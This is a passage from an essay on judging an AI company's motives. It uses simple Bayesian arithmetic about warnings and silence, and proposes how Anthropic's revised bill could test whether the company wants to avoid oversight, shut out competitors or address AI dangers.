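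A little arithmetic shows what goes wrong. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is manipulative. They expect a manipulative company to publish a warning 60% of the time and a sincere one 90% of the time. If the company warns, the chance that it is manipulative falls:

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9) = 40%

If it stays silent, the chance rises:

0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%

With different numbers, a warning could be evidence of manipulation, but silence would then be evidence against it. Both can't be evidence of manipulation, so a critic who becomes surer of it whatever the company does is no longer learning from the company's behaviour.

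Admirers make the same mistake when they treat a company's warnings as honesty and its silence as prudence. Karpf says that nobody can read Amodei's essay neutrally, because people who trust him see responsible leadership and others see salesmanship. That may be true of an essay, but readers can judge a company's actions more neutrally if they say beforehand what would change their minds.

Anthropic has promised to revise its bill, which offers a good opportunity to test its motives. If it mainly wants to avoid oversight, the new text should leave evaluators unlicensed and the government's power to block models as narrow as before. If it wants to shut out competitors, the text should include costly requirements with no exemption for small companies. If it is sincerely worried about AI's dangers, it should accept licensed evaluators and a faster way to block its own models, and exempt start-ups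 that pose little danger.
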